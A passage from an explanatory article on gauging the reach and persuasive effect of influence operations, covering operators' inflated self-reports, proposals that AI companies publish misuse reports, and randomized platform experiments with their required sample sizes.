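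Operators' own accounts of their campaigns usually overstate their reach and effect, because operators want to impress their superiors or clients. Some claim credit for events they didn't cause. Fake followers and views can also inflate exposure figures. Internal reports are more believable when they are unflattering, as when a Chinese police unit admitted that very few of its posts had drawn much response.

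There have probably been more operations than have been recorded, but operators probably exaggerate their successes. The average reach of an operation is harder to judge, because early bans and undetected successes lower the known figures while fake engagement raises them.

### What platforms could add

Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that AI companies should report misuse regularly, as social media companies have learned to do. These reports would be most useful if they also included failures and ordinary cases. An AI company could share the text it had traced to an operation, and a platform could then determine how many real users saw it, for how long, and who they were. Meta already gives qualified outside researchers access to a research archive on influence operations.

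Data on views would still not show whether people changed their minds. Platforms could survey people who had seen a network's posts and similar people who hadn't, but the groups might have differed from the start. For a stronger comparison, a platform could hide a suspected operation's posts from a random half of users while investigators were still confirming the operation, then survey both halves. The other half might see deceptive posts for a few days, so the experiment would need independent ethical review.

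Such a study would also have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05-point change in the opinions of those who saw an operation, a simple comparison would need about 16 million exposed people in each group. That change is the lowest estimate for an advert in Chen and colleagues' model. For a 0.7-point change, the median expert's estimate, it would need about 80,000 in each group. Most operations in the published reports probably never reached that many people.
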